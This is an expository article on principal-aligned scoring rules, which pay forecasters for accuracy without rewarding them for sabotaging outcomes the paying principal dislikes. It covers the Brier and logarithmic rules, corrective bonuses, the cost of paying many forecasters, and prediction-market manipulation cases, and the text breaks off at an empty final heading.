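# Principal-aligned scoring rules: paying forecasters without rewarding outcomes the designer dislikes

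## How a payment for accuracy can become a payment for harm

A scoring rule is a formula that sets a forecaster's payment based on the probability they gave each possible outcome and which outcome happened. Meteorologists use scoring rules to grade weather forecasts, and engineers use them to train predictive models. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a given event occurs, reward accuracy in a similar way through prices. The usual theory assumes that the forecaster cannot affect the outcome, but principal-aligned scoring rules are designed for forecasters who can. The principal, the person or body that requests and pays for the forecast, sets the payments so that the forecaster cannot expect to earn more by bringing about something the principal dislikes.

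The term "principal-aligned" comes from Shi, Conitzer and Guo's *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (2009), whose abstract gives two examples of prediction markets that can reward harm. The first is a market on whether a terrorist attack will happen. If a contract costs five cents and pays a dollar after an attack, anyone able to carry out the attack can multiply his stake by twenty. The second is a market inside a company on whether a product release will succeed. An employee who bets against the release has a reason to sabotage it, and the employees who know most about the product are usually the best placed to do so.

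The terrorism example had a precedent. In 2003 DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, was preparing the Policy Analysis Market, where traders would bet on political, economic and military developments in the Middle East. On 28 July two senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, attacked the project as a market in terrorism, and critics objected that terrorists could trade on their own plans. The Department of Defense cancelled it the next day, and John Poindexter, the official in charge of the programme, resigned soon afterwards. The market had not opened, so it is unknown whether terrorists would have traded on their plans.

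In April 2026, someone may have tampered with a weather sensor to win bets on the temperature in Paris. Polymarket, a large prediction-market platform, used readings from a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport to settle contracts on the city's highest temperature each day. On the evening of 15 April, with the day already cooling, the reading jumped from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C in twelve minutes, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. One trader made more than US$21,000 by betting that 18 °C would not be the day's maximum. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim's *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (2026) reports that a similar jump on 6 April brought a Polymarket user $14,000. The French weather service inspected the station and filed a police complaint for tampering, and Polymarket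 moved its Paris contracts to a station at another airport. Neither report identifies a culprit or a confirmed cause. If the suspicion is right, someone changed which bets paid out by altering the recorded temperature.

Regulators made a firmer finding in a second case, but it concerned price manipulation. On 31 July 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, settled with George Santos, a former congressman who had traded contracts on whether he would attend the State of the Union address. The commission found that he had made misleading public statements about his plans to move the price in favour of whichever position he held. Mondaq's *CFTC Targets George Santos For Manipulative Trading In State Of The Union* describes the case as the commission's first action for manipulation in a prediction market. Santos agreed to give up about $17,500 in profits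 and pay a penalty of the same size; he did not admit wrongdoing, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Enforcement Brings Another Event Contracts Case*. Benzinga's *George Santos Bet Against His Own State of the Union Attendance* (2026) reports that he missed the address because his flight was cancelled, so the case does not show that he stayed away to win a bet.

Lawyers have begun to treat this kind of exposure as a problem distinct from insider trading. In *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*, Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026) distinguish traders who use confidential information from traders who have actual or potential influence over the event. Some platforms forbid people with such influence from trading on the event, even if they never use that influence. A ban is sensible when outsiders know enough to make good forecasts. But the company with the product launch has to ask its own engineers,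 nearly all of whom could delay the launch, so it needs to change what it pays them for instead of excluding them.

### What a proper scoring rule pays for

A forecaster reports probabilities r, outcome i occurs, and the forecaster receives a payment S(r, i). A forecaster who believes the probabilities are p expects a payment equal to the average of S(r, i) over the outcomes, weighted by p_i. The rule is proper if, for every p, no report has a higher expected payment than the honest one, r = p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected payment. A flat fee is proper because it gives forecasters no reason to lie, but it is not strictly proper, and it also gives them no reason to gather information.

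The quantity that matters for the rest of the subject is what an honest forecaster expects to earn:

G(p) = Σ p_i S(p, i)

For every proper rule this function, G, is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downward. For a fixed report r, the expected payment is an average of fixed numbers, weighted by the true probabilities p, so its graph over p is a straight line (or a flat plane, with more than two outcomes). Each possible report gives one such line. Under a proper rule, an honest report always puts the forecaster on the highest line at p. G is therefore the upper edge of all these lines, and such an edge can only bend upward.

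Conversely, any convex function G defines a proper rule. If outcome i occurs, the rule pays the height that the tangent to G at the reported r reaches at the point where i is certain. The rule is strictly proper exactly when G has no straight stretches. The statistician Leonard Savage set out this correspondence between proper rules and convex functions in 1971, and Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery generalized it in 2007.

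The company's question has two outcomes, "launch" and "no launch". Suppose it pays by the Brier rule, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, in a version where higher scores are better. A forecaster who reports probability r of a launch receives 2r − r² if the launch happens and 1 − r² if it does not. Her expected payment, if she believes the probability is p, works out as

p² − p + 1 − (r − p)²

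Only the last term contains her report. That term is zero when she reports honestly and grows with the square of her error, so the rule is strictly proper. Her expected payment for an honest report is G(p) = p² − p + 1.

| Believed and reported chance of launch | Payment if it launches | Payment if it does not | Expected payment G(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
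| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

An engineer who believes the launch has a 0.2 chance of success expects a payment of 0.84 if she reports that belief and does nothing else. If she first makes failure certain, for example by deleting a critical component, and then reports 0, she receives 1.00. Her forecast is honest in both cases, but the sabotage makes it perfectly accurate and raises her expected payment by 0.16.

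The same curve also discourages the engineer from helping the project. If she raised the chance of a launch from 0.2 to 0.4, her expected payment would fall from 0.84 to 0.76, because the outcome would be harder to predict. Starting from 0.2, she gains from helping only if she can raise the chance above 0.8. The temptation to sabotage is largest when launch and failure are equally likely, because making either outcome certain adds p(1 − p) to her expected payment, which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 1/2.

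Every strictly proper scoring rule rewards predictability, not just the Brier rule. Any uncertain p is a mixture of certainties, and because G is strictly convex, G(p) is less than the same mixture of G's values at those certainties. At least one certain outcome must therefore pay the forecaster more than the uncertain situation does. The logarithmic rule pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so its G(p) is the negative of Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. The Brier rule rewards predictability equally whichever outcome becomes predictable, although the company cares a great deal which one does.

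### Three points of influence

The engineer in the example acts before she reports. Her intervention changes the probabilities from p to p', which is called a shift, and her gain is G(p') − G(p).

She could also act after reporting. Once she has reported 0.2, her payment will be 0.36 for a launch and 0.96 for a failure, so she is like a trader who has bet against the launch. Making failure certain raises her expected payment from 0.84 to 0.96. A colleague who reported 0.8 holds the opposite bet and gains if the launch succeeds. Under the Brier rule, the payment for a launch minus the payment for a failure is 2r − 1, so a forecaster is paid more for a launch if she reported above one half and more for a failure if she reported below it. A forecaster who plans the sabotage in advance can earn even more by reporting 0 from the start. If the suspicions are correct, the Paris temperature bets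 were of this type, with the bets placed before the temperature rose.

A forecaster can also influence the outcome through the people who read the forecast. Suppose that the company's board funds the project according to the engineer's report, so that a report of r leads to a true launch probability of 0.1 + 0.6r. The only accurate report is then 0.25, which gives her an expected payment of 0.8125. If she reports 0 instead, the board cuts the budget, the chance of a launch drops to 0.1, and her expected payment rises to 0.90. She has influenced the launch only through her report. That report is also false, even though the rule is strictly proper, because the definition of properness assumes that p doesn't depend on the report, and this assumption fails when somebody acts on the forecast.

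These calculations assume that the forecaster is risk-neutral, caring only about her expected payment and not about the outcome itself, and that her actions require no money or effort and carry no risk of punishment. Both assumptions hold until a later section on forecasters with costs and stakes of their own. Risk-neutrality matters little in the sabotage example, since a sure 1.00 is more than either payment the engineer could receive by leaving the launch alone (0.36 or 0.96).

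Free action is a much stronger assumption, and there is evidence that it doesn't hold in ordinary markets. *Market Sabotage is Rare*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, finds very few people who bet against a company's shares and then damaged the company. In 2002 a system administrator bought options that would gain if the share price of the brokerage PaineWebber fell, then planted destructive code in its computers. He lost money and was caught. In 2010 someone who had bet against a European firm poisoned its chief executive, who survived, and the attacker was also caught. The post concludes that prediction markets run a substantial risk of sabotage only on events that are far easier to influence than the value of a firm.

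That conclusion is reassuring for stock exchanges, but less so for temperature sensors or a launch that depends on one engineer's work. Assuming that sabotage is free is also the cautious choice for a designer, because a rule that removes the gain from sabotage in that case also removes it when sabotage is expensive, provided that doing harm costs the forecaster at least as much as doing nothing.

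### The definition of principal-aligned

To say which shifts are harmful, the principal has to put numbers on the outcomes. Let u_i be the value of outcome i to the principal, and let u·p be the sum of the u_i weighted by their probabilities, which is the principal's expected utility. A scoring rule is principal-aligned if the forecaster's expected payment never rises through a shift that lowers the principal's expected utility. In symbols, for all distributions p and p':

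if u·p' < u·p, then G(p') ≤ G(p)

The Brier rule fails this test. If a launch is worth 1 to the company and a failure 0, lowering the chance of a launch from 0.2 to 0 reduces the company's expected utility by 0.2 but raises the engineer's expected payment by 0.16.

The condition is stated only for honest reports, but it covers harm at all three points of influence. Under a proper rule, a forecaster who faces the probabilities p' can expect at most G(p'), whatever she has reported. This bound still holds if she harms the principal after reporting or by way of the board, and alignment ensures that G(p') is no higher than the G(p) she would have expected from reporting honestly and not interfering. The condition does not ensure honesty in the case of the board, since a forecaster may still exaggerate in the direction that the principal likes.

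A flat fee also passes the test, since it never rises. Aligned rules that still pay for information are harder to find, because when the forecaster can bring about any shift, her expected payment can depend on p only through the single number u·p.

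## One forecaster who can do anything: paying only for expected utility

Shi and colleagues characterize all principal-aligned proper scoring rules. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) explains that each forecaster in the model reports only once. This rules out bluffing, where a trader misleads the others early to profit later by correcting their mistakes.

Suppose there is only one forecaster and she can bring about any shift. The aligned rules then follow in a few steps from the definition of alignment and the convexity of G.

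### Equal value, equal pay

Suppose the company's project has three possible outcomes: an on-time launch, worth 1 to the company; a late launch, worth 1/2; and a cancellation, worth 0. A guaranteed late launch and a coin flip between an on-time launch and a cancellation both have an expected utility of 1/2. The definition of alignment doesn't compare these two situations directly, since neither is worse than the other, but it still implies that the company must offer the same expected payment in both.

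To see why, suppose an honest forecaster expects a payment of 0.9 from the certain late launch and 0.8 from the coin flip. Starting from the coin flip, she could shift the probabilities to 0.99 for a late launch and 0.01 for a cancellation. This would lower the company's expected utility from 0.5 to 0.495, so an aligned rule may not pay her more than 0.8 on average. But if she reports that a late launch is certain, she receives 0.9 whenever the launch is late and some other payment, possibly very low, when the company cancels. As long as that other payment is finite, she can bring her expected payment close to 0.9 by making the chance of cancellation small enough, such as one in a million. The rule would then reward her for lowering the company's expected utility.

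Nothing here depends on the particular numbers. If two distributions have the same expected utility and one pays better, a forecaster can gain by moving from the worse-paid one to a slightly spoiled version of the better-paid one. (When both already have the lowest possible expected utility, the contradiction comes from starting at a slightly improved version of the worse-paid one instead.) So the expected payment depends on the distribution only through its expected utility:

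G(p) = g(u·p)

for some function g of a single number. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, reach a parallel result for experts who recommend actions, by comparing every distribution with a gamble between the best and the worst outcome. The same comparison gives g a concrete meaning. For the company, g(m) is what the forecaster expects to earn when the project is a gamble between an on-time launch and a cancellation, with a chance m of the launch.

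The function g is convex because G is convex and the expected utility changes at a constant rate as probability moves from the worst outcome to the best. It also never decreases, since otherwise the forecaster would profit from some harmful shift. Conversely, every convex function g that never decreases produces an aligned rule, because a shift that lowers u·p cannot raise g(u·p).

### The payments

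The company still has to turn g into an amount of money for each report and outcome. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, states the general formula that gives the payments of any proper rule from its G, using the tangent at the reported distribution. For G(p) = g(u·p) the formula becomes

S(r, i) = g(u·r) + g'(u·r)(u_i − u·r)

where g' is the slope of g. If g has a corner, any slope between those on its two sides will do.

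Let m = u·r be the expected utility implied by the report. The payment depends on the report only through m, so the company could ask for m alone. If the true distribution is p, the forecaster expects a payment of g(m) + g'(m)(u·p − m), which is the value at u·p of the tangent to g at m. Because g is convex, the tangent never rises above it, so she can't expect more than g(u·p), and she expects exactly that if she reports honestly.

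If a report assigns an outcome zero probability and that outcome happens, the company may pay less than the formula specifies. An honest forecaster expects never to receive this lower payment, so her incentives stay the same.

According to Boutilier, the forecasters in Shi and colleagues' model act on the outcome after they have reported. The formula gives direct protection at that stage because m is already fixed, and the outcome affects the payment only through u_i multiplied by g'(m).

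Because g never decreases, g'(m) is not negative. So from then on, her expected payment rises with the company's expected utility or stays level, and she can't increase it by harming the company. This holds even if she reported carelessly or lied.

### Launch or no launch: a bonus on the Brier rule

With only two outcomes, a launch worth 1 and a failure worth 0, the expected utility is the probability of a launch. G and g are then the same function, and a rule is aligned if its G never decreases.

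*Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (Cai, Mahdian and colleagues, 2013) gives the payments for two outcomes: g(r) + (1 − r)g'(r) if the event happens and g(r) − r·g'(r) if it does not. The first payment minus the second is g'(r), so the slope of g at r is the size of the forecaster's bet on the launch, or against it where the slope is negative. The Brier rule's slope, 2r − 1, is lowest at r = 0, where the forecaster receives 1 for a failure and nothing for a launch.

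The company can cancel that bet by paying a bonus of 1 whenever the product launches. The bonus doesn't depend on the report, so the rule remains strictly proper. It adds p to the expected payment, which becomes

G(p) = p² − p + 1 + p = 1 + p²

| Believed and reported chance of launch | Payment if it launches | Payment if it does not | Expected payment G(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
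| 0.2 | 1.36 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 1.96 | 0.36 | 1.64 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

The engineer who believes the launch has a 0.2 chance of success now expects 1.04 if she leaves the project alone. If she makes failure certain and reports 0, she gets 1.00, so the sabotage that used to earn her 0.16 now costs her 0.04. Sabotage after she has reported 0.2 is worse still, because she would get a certain 0.96 and lose the chance at 1.36.

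A smaller bonus would not be enough. A bonus of b adds b to the slope of G everywhere, and because a convex curve has its lowest slope at the left end, the condition for alignment is

b ≥ −G'(0)

For the Brier rule this means a bonus of at least 1. With a bonus of 1/2, the engineer who gives the launch a 0.2 chance of success would expect 0.94 from an honest forecast and 1.00 from sabotage. She would still gain by making failure certain whenever the chance of success was below one half. The intuition behind such subsidies, according to Chen and Pennock, is that the forecaster's benefit from the outcome the company wants has to exceed anything she could earn by manipulating the event.

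No finite bonus fully fixes the logarithmic rule. Its usual form, as Chen and Pennock write it, already includes a fixed amount for each outcome, which can serve as the bonus. With natural logarithms, the slope of G is log(p/(1 − p)), which falls without limit as p approaches 0. A forecaster who reports a tiny chance of a launch therefore loses an enormous amount if the launch happens, and any given bonus is too small to offset this loss once the reported chance is low enough.

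The remaining incentive to harm the launch shrinks quickly as the bonus grows, though. With a bonus of b, the forecaster can gain at most log(1 + e^(−b)) by harming the launch. For b = 5 that is about 0.007, and making failure certain benefits the forecaster only if the launch's chance of success was below roughly 1.8 per cent. Even a small cost of sabotage would outweigh that gain. The company could also refuse reports below 0.01 or above 0.99. This limits how much more the forecaster can earn from failure than from success, and a bonus of 4.6 cancels that difference, but the company then learns nothing about differences among chances below one per cent.

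The bonus doesn't weaken the reward for accuracy. Shi, Conitzer and Guo define a measure of that reward in their *Erratum to: Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions* (2009). A rule provides incentive c if, for every fixed dummy report a lazy forecaster might submit, there is some distribution under which honesty would raise her expected payment by at least c. Under the Brier rule, with or without the bonus, an error lowers her expected payment by the square of the error. The safest dummy report is 1/2, which lowers it by 1/4 when the launch is certain to succeed or certain to fail, so both versions provide incentive 1/4.

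The company pays 1 more for every launch. It could deduct a fixed amount from every payment without changing anyone's incentives, but a forecaster who reports 1 and then sees the launch fail already receives nothing, so any deduction would leave her owing the company money.

### What the company can no longer buy

With two outcomes, a bonus repairs the Brier rule because no two distributions have the same expected utility. With a third outcome, different distributions can have the same expected utility. For any number of outcomes, a common form of the Brier rule pays twice the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all her reported probabilities. An honest forecaster expects a payment equal to the sum of the squares of the true probabilities. That sum is 1 if the launch is certain to be late and 1/2 if it is equally likely to be on time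 or cancelled.

Suppose the company adds a bonus of 100 times the utility of the outcome. Facing the coin flip, the forecaster expects to receive 50.5. If she shifts the probabilities to 0.999 for a late launch and 0.001 for a cancellation, she expects about 50.95. The shift gains her about 0.45 and lowers the company's expected utility by 0.0005. If the bonus were larger, she could still gain by causing a smaller harm. No other set of bonuses would remove this incentive, because bonuses only add a linear term to G, and the sum of squares curves across distributions that are equally good for the company.

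An aligned rule removes that curvature. With g(m) = 1 + m², the same function as in the two-outcome case, the payment for an implied expected utility of m is 1 − m² + 2m·u_i. The certain late launch and the coin flip both imply m = 1/2, so either forecast pays 0.75 for a cancellation, 1.25 for a late launch and 1.75 for an on-time launch. A forecaster who knows the launch will be late earns 1.25, and one who faces the coin flip earns 0.75 or 1.75 with equal probability, which also averages 1.25.

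Each would earn the same by submitting the other's forecast. The company may care a great deal about the difference, for instance because it has to decide whether to book advertising for the planned date, but the rule gives nobody a reason to report it correctly. With n outcomes, a full forecast contains n − 1 independent probabilities, but the company can pay for only one number.

The rule is still proper, so an honest full report is among the best reports, and a forecaster with no reason to lie may well give one. The missing incentive matters more when the information takes work to find. Under the aligned rule, an engineer who believes that on-time launch and cancellation are equally likely can raise her expected payment from 1.25 to 1.50 by finding out which it will be. If she already knows that the expected utility is 1/2, and would only learn whether the launch will be late or is equally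 likely to be on time or cancelled, her research does not raise her expected payment.

The incentive measure doesn't reflect this loss. The aligned three-outcome rule still provides an incentive of 1/4, because a forecaster who always reports an expected utility of 1/2 loses 1/4 when the best or the worst outcome is certain.

Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, study rules for eliciting one feature of a distribution, such as its mean, instead of the whole distribution. They prove that G must be flat across any set of beliefs for which the same report is best. An aligned rule is in effect one of these, with expected utility as the feature. Oesterheld and Conitzer find the same limit when an expert recommends an action. The principal can't strictly reward honesty about the probability of a particular outcome, or about how widely the utility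 varies.

This result does not depend on how strongly the company prefers one outcome to another, because the definition treats a harm of one part in a million the same as the loss of the whole project. Even the slightest preference rules out paying for anything except expected utility. If the company were indifferent among the outcomes, no shift could harm it and every proper rule would be aligned.

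A company that can tolerate small harms can restore some of the reward for detail. Suppose the slope of g is at least 1 everywhere, and the company adds the three-outcome Brier score at one-hundredth of its usual size. A forecaster who knows that the launch will be late then earns 0.015 more by saying so than by reporting the coin flip. The expected value of the full-sized Brier score lies between 1/3 and 1, so a shift can raise the added part by at most 0.0067. The forecaster can therefore gain from a harmful shift only if it lowers the company's expected utility by less than 0.0067. Enlarging the added score increases the reward for detail, but the harm the company might suffer grows in proportion.

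If the possible actions differ in value by at least a known minimum, the company can avoid even that harm. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows this for forecasts that guide a choice between actions. The principal pays according to utility and adds a strictly proper score too small to outweigh the minimum difference. No such minimum exists when the forecaster can bring about any shift, because she can always make things worse by a smaller amount.

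### Aligned is not neutral

The company can remove the forecaster's interest in the outcome only by going back to a flat fee, because if no shift can change her expected payment, G must be the same for every distribution. Any rule that pays for information makes some distributions more profitable for her than others, and an aligned rule makes the ones the principal prefers at least as profitable as the rest.

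Under the Brier rule with the bonus, the engineer who raises the chance of a launch from 0.2 to 0.4 increases her expected payment from 1.04 to 1.16, whereas the plain Brier rule lowered her expected payment for the same improvement. Cai and colleagues describe principal-aligned rules as rules that "incentivize beneficial actions", a stronger description than Chen and Pennock's, which is that the rules avoid rewarding harm. The definition requires only the weaker property, but a rule that pays for information has to reward at least some improvements.

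The company may welcome the extra effort, but the reward also affects the forecast. In the earlier board example, a report of r led to a launch probability of 0.1 + 0.6r. Under the rule with the bonus, the engineer expects a payment of 1.0625 if she gives the accurate report of 0.25. If she reports 1, the board funds the project fully, the chance of a launch rises to 0.7, and she expects 1.40. The plain rule gave her a reason to talk the project down, but the bonus gives her a reason to call the launch certain when it has a 30% chance of failing. The launch becomes more likely, but the board bases its budget on a false forecast. Whether that is a good result depends on the cost of the funding, which the utilities of 1 and 0 leave out. Misstated utilities are a separate problem.

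The payment also depends on the recorded outcome. If an ice-cream seller with a higher utility for hot days bought temperature forecasts under an aligned rule, the payment would reward a forecaster for warming the sensor.

The definition doesn't cover one kind of harm, because it considers how an action changes the probabilities but not what the forecaster learns from it. Suppose a slow series of tests gives the launch a chance of 0.5, and the engineer has to report before the tests end. Her expected payment is 1.25. She could instead run a crude test that settles the matter early, with a 0.48 chance of a launch, and see the result before she reports. She would then receive 2.00 if the launch goes ahead and 1.00 if it doesn't, for an expected payment of 1.48. The company's expected utility falls by 0.02 while her expected payment rises by 0.23, even though the rule is aligned. A forecaster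 who could do anything would have no use for the crude test, since she could make the launch certain and collect 2.00. The gap matters for forecasters with less power, who may find it easier to settle the outcome early than to bring about a good one.

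## Many forecasters: why the bill grows with their number

If the company asks twenty engineers about the launch instead of one, any of them could delete the critical component, so each needs a payment that makes sabotage unprofitable. The company therefore has to pay all twenty the bonus that fixed the Brier rule for one. Shi and colleagues' "overpayment" result shows that every principal-aligned mechanism has this problem. Roughly, with n forecasters, any such mechanism will in the worst case cost the principal on the order of n times as much as a mechanism that is not aligned. (On the order of n means that the ratio stays between two fixed multiples of n, however large n becomes.) *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) describes the same cost as a subsidy that grows linearly with the number of forecasters.

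### What the comparison holds fixed

A company can halve the cost of any mechanism by halving every payment, and a proper rule will stay proper and an aligned rule will stay aligned. If it pays nothing, the mechanism is still aligned and costs nothing. Comparing costs therefore makes sense only between mechanisms that give forecasters equally strong reasons to find out the truth and report it.

Shi and colleagues define incentive c as the amount by which honesty must beat any fixed dummy report under at least one distribution. Their erratum, which corrects the paper's original definition, also covers groups. A mechanism in which everyone reports once guarantees incentive c if the rule facing each forecaster provides incentive c for every combination of reports the others might make.

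The words "every combination" greatly affect the cost. Even if nineteen engineers have already reported that the launch is certain, the twentieth must stand to lose c in some circumstances by submitting a dummy report. The company might well want this, since the nineteen could be wrong. But the definition covers only fixed dummy reports, so it doesn't stop the twentieth engineer from copying her colleagues. To prevent that, the company would have to collect the reports in secret.

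### Why an ordinary market is cheap

In a market scoring rule, a design by the economist Robin Hanson, anyone may replace the current forecast with a new one. Each forecaster receives the score of her forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. Suppose the company multiplies the Brier payments by $400 and opens the market at 1/2. Three engineers then report in turn. The first raises the forecast to 0.7, the second raises it to 0.9, and the third agrees and leaves it there.

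| Change in the forecast | Payment if it launches | Payment if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | $64 | −$96 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | $32 | −$128 |
| 0.9 to 0.9 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $96 | −$224 |

The score of the 0.7 forecast cancels in these sums because the company pays it to the first engineer and deducts it from the second engineer's payment. The scores of all forecasts between the opening and final ones cancel in the same way, so the company's total bill is the final forecast's score minus the opening forecast's score. The opening forecast of 1/2 scores $300 whatever happens, and no forecast can score more than $400, so the company pays at most $100 however many engineers it asks.

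Each engineer still has an incentive of $100. The amount deducted for the previous forecast doesn't depend on what she reports, so her incentive in the market is the Brier rule's 1/4 multiplied by $400.

The maximum bill equals the incentive because both measure how far a forecast of 1/2 can fall short of a perfect one. For the logarithmic version, Chen and Pennock give the maximum loss as b log m if all m outcomes start out equally likely, where b is the scale of the payments. The incentive is also b log m, which doesn't depend on the number of forecasters.

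Other designs cost even less. Chen and Pennock describe shared scoring rules, which pay each expert for the difference between her performance and the average of the others, so that the experts pay one another and the company pays nothing. But a rational forecaster may refuse to take part in a zero-sum scheme, since anyone willing to bet against her probably knows something she doesn't. In a subsidized market, the company's money gives her a reason to take part despite that risk. The factor of n in the overpayment result is best read as a comparison with a subsidized market.

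### How the market pays for failure

The subtraction that keeps the market cheap can also reward sabotage. Suppose a fourth engineer arrives when the forecast stands at 0.9. She agrees with it, so she expects to earn nothing by reporting honestly. If she instead makes failure certain and reports 0, she receives $324.

Under the plain Brier rule at the same scale, an engineer forecasting alone would gain only $36 by the same sabotage, because her honest forecast of 0.9 would already have earned her a good deal. The market instead pays her for improving on the current forecast, so she can profit by making that forecast wrong. After a forecast of q, an honest forecaster who believes the probability is p expects to earn 400(p − q)². A saboteur who ensures that the launch fails makes p equal to 0 and can therefore earn 400q², which grows with her colleagues' confidence that the launch will succeed.

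Her colleagues supply most of the money. If the launch fails, the first two engineers owe $96 and $128, and the company adds $100. The company's bill stays within its limit, so its accounts would look normal. Di and colleagues describe a milder version of this worry, in which employees slack off on a project because they would profit in the market from a delay.

The company could try to repair the market with a bonus for a successful launch, as it did for one engineer. For the expected payment never to fall as p rises, the bonus after a forecast of q has to be at least 800q dollars. The company can recover part of this by charging each engineer a fee of 400q² dollars. Her expected payment for an honest report is then

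400(p − q)² + 800qp − 400q² = 400p²

The formula no longer includes the previous forecast, so each engineer receives what she would get if she were forecasting alone, and nothing cancels between one engineer's payment and the next. Twenty engineers who correctly report that the launch is certain receive $400 each. The total is $8,000, compared with $100 in the unrepaired market.

### The least an aligned mechanism can cost

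A different aligned rule can cost less than $8,000, but there is a limit. The argument for the limit also assumes that an honest forecaster never expects to lose money, whatever she believes about the launch. This is similar to individual rationality, the requirement that people be better off taking part than staying away, which Chen and Pennock list among the usual aims of a prediction mechanism.

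Let g(p) be what one engineer expects to earn from an honest report when the chance of a launch is p and her colleagues' reports are fixed. Alignment means g never decreases, and the new assumption means g is never negative.

Now suppose she is lazy and always reports a one-in-a-million chance of a launch. If the launch fails, she receives almost exactly g(0), which is at least zero. If it succeeds, she receives no less than that, because an aligned rule never pays her more for a failure than for a success once she has made such a report. So she is practically guaranteed not to lose money. (The dummy report is one in a million instead of zero because a rule may attach a special penalty to a report of exactly zero. The tiny shortfall vanishes as the reported chance shrinks.)

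Incentive c requires that in some circumstances an honest report earns at least c more than this lazy one, so g(p) must be at least c for some p. Since g never decreases, g(1) is also at least c. An engineer who correctly reports that the launch is certain must therefore receive at least c.

This holds for each engineer whatever the others report, including when all of them report that the launch is certain. If they are all right, the company owes each of the n engineers at least c, or at least nc in total. With three or more outcomes, the same reasoning applies to the outcome the company likes best, because the expected payment depends only on the company's expected utility.

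The argument also explains why the company can't save money on engineers who only confirm what it has already heard. The twentieth engineer might discover that the launch will fail, so her payment has to depend on which report she makes. An ordinary market can pay her for an accurate warning. An aligned mechanism can't pay her more if the launch fails than if it succeeds, so it has to pay her when the launch succeeds and withhold the money if her report was wrong.

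Conitzer (2012), in *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory*, examines several ways of paying a group with proper scoring rules. He points out that a principal who pays every agent separately pays repeatedly for the same information. In his setting, the principal can avoid this by paying each agent only for what that agent adds to the information already reported. Because of the lower bound, a company that also requires alignment and incentive c cannot do this.

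### A share that reaches the limit

The company can reduce its bill to exactly nc with a simple offer. Each engineer may buy one $100 share, which pays $200 if the product launches and nothing otherwise. An engineer buys the share if they believe the chance of a launch is above one half and declines if they believe it is below.

Sabotage never helps her, because she can bet on the launch but not against it. If she has bought the share, a failure costs her the $200. If she has declined it, her payment doesn't depend on whether the launch succeeds.

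The offer provides an incentive of 100, because an engineer who always declines misses a gain of $100 when the launch is certain, and one who always buys loses $100 when failure is certain. The company has to sell only whole shares. If it also sold half shares, a lazy engineer could always buy half a share and never miss the best payment by more than $50, so the incentive would fall to 50.

If all twenty engineers buy and the product launches, the company pays $2,000 net of the price of the shares. That is twenty times the market's maximum of $100, consistent with the theorem. The table compares the expected cost of the three schemes when every engineer believes and reports the true chance of a launch.

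| Chance of launch | Market scoring rule | Twenty shares | Twenty Brier payments with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.2 | $36 | $0 | $320 |
| 0.5 | $0 | $0 | $2,000 |
| 0.8 | $36 | $1,200 | $5,120 |
| 1 | $100 | $2,000 | $8,000 |

The shares cost less than the market when the launch is likely to fail, and the company makes large payments only when it gets the outcome it wants. A firm that expects to earn millions from the product may not mind paying $2,000 on the day it launches. The shares are less suitable for a public body that wants forecasts of whether a disaster will be avoided, because it would pay the full amount whenever the disaster is avoided, which is nearly every time.

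The shares cost less than the Brier payments partly because they give the company less information and the engineers less reason to do research. The company learns only whether each engineer puts the chance above or below one half. If an engineer starts out thinking that success and failure are equally likely, finding out which it will be raises her expected payment by $50 under the share offer and by $100 under the Brier rule with the bonus. Both schemes still provide incentive 100, because the measure depends only on the circumstances in which a lazy report does worst, not on how often they arise.

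A strictly proper rule can also come close to the limit. If g(p) is $144 times the tenth power of p, the rule provides an incentive of about 100, and an honest engineer's expected payment is never more than $144. But an engineer who believes the chance of a launch is 0.3 and reports 0.1 loses less than a tenth of a cent. The rule rewards accuracy almost entirely at high probabilities, so a company that wants early warning of trouble would get little for its money.

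### When forecasters cannot be made to pay

An ordinary market is cheap only because forecasters who are wrong pay for part of it. In the earlier example, the first two engineers owed a total of $224 after a failure. A company may find it hard to collect such debts from its own staff, and if it can't, the ordinary market is no longer cheap by comparison.

Under any proper rule, an engineer who always reports certain failure must sometimes earn at least c less than an honest one. This gap is widest when the launch is certain. If no engineer may ever owe money, the one who always reports failure receives at least zero in that case, so the honest one must receive at least c. Twenty engineers who correctly report a certain launch therefore cost at least 20c, whether or not the rule is aligned. Without alignment, the company can achieve that minimum by paying each engineer $100 for a correct call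 and nothing for a wrong one.

Alignment now doubles the cost. By the same reasoning, an honest report of certain failure must also earn at least c. An aligned rule must therefore guarantee almost c, whatever happens, to an engineer who reports a tiny chance of a launch, so a correct report of a certain launch must earn c more, or 2c. The company could give each engineer $100 and let her keep it or spend it on the share. Twenty engineers would then cost up to $4,000, compared with $2,000 for the payments that ignore alignment.

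So in a workplace where nobody can lose money, principal alignment doubles the bill instead of multiplying it by twenty. The theorem's larger factor applies to companies that could run a market where forecasters can lose money.

### Paying less

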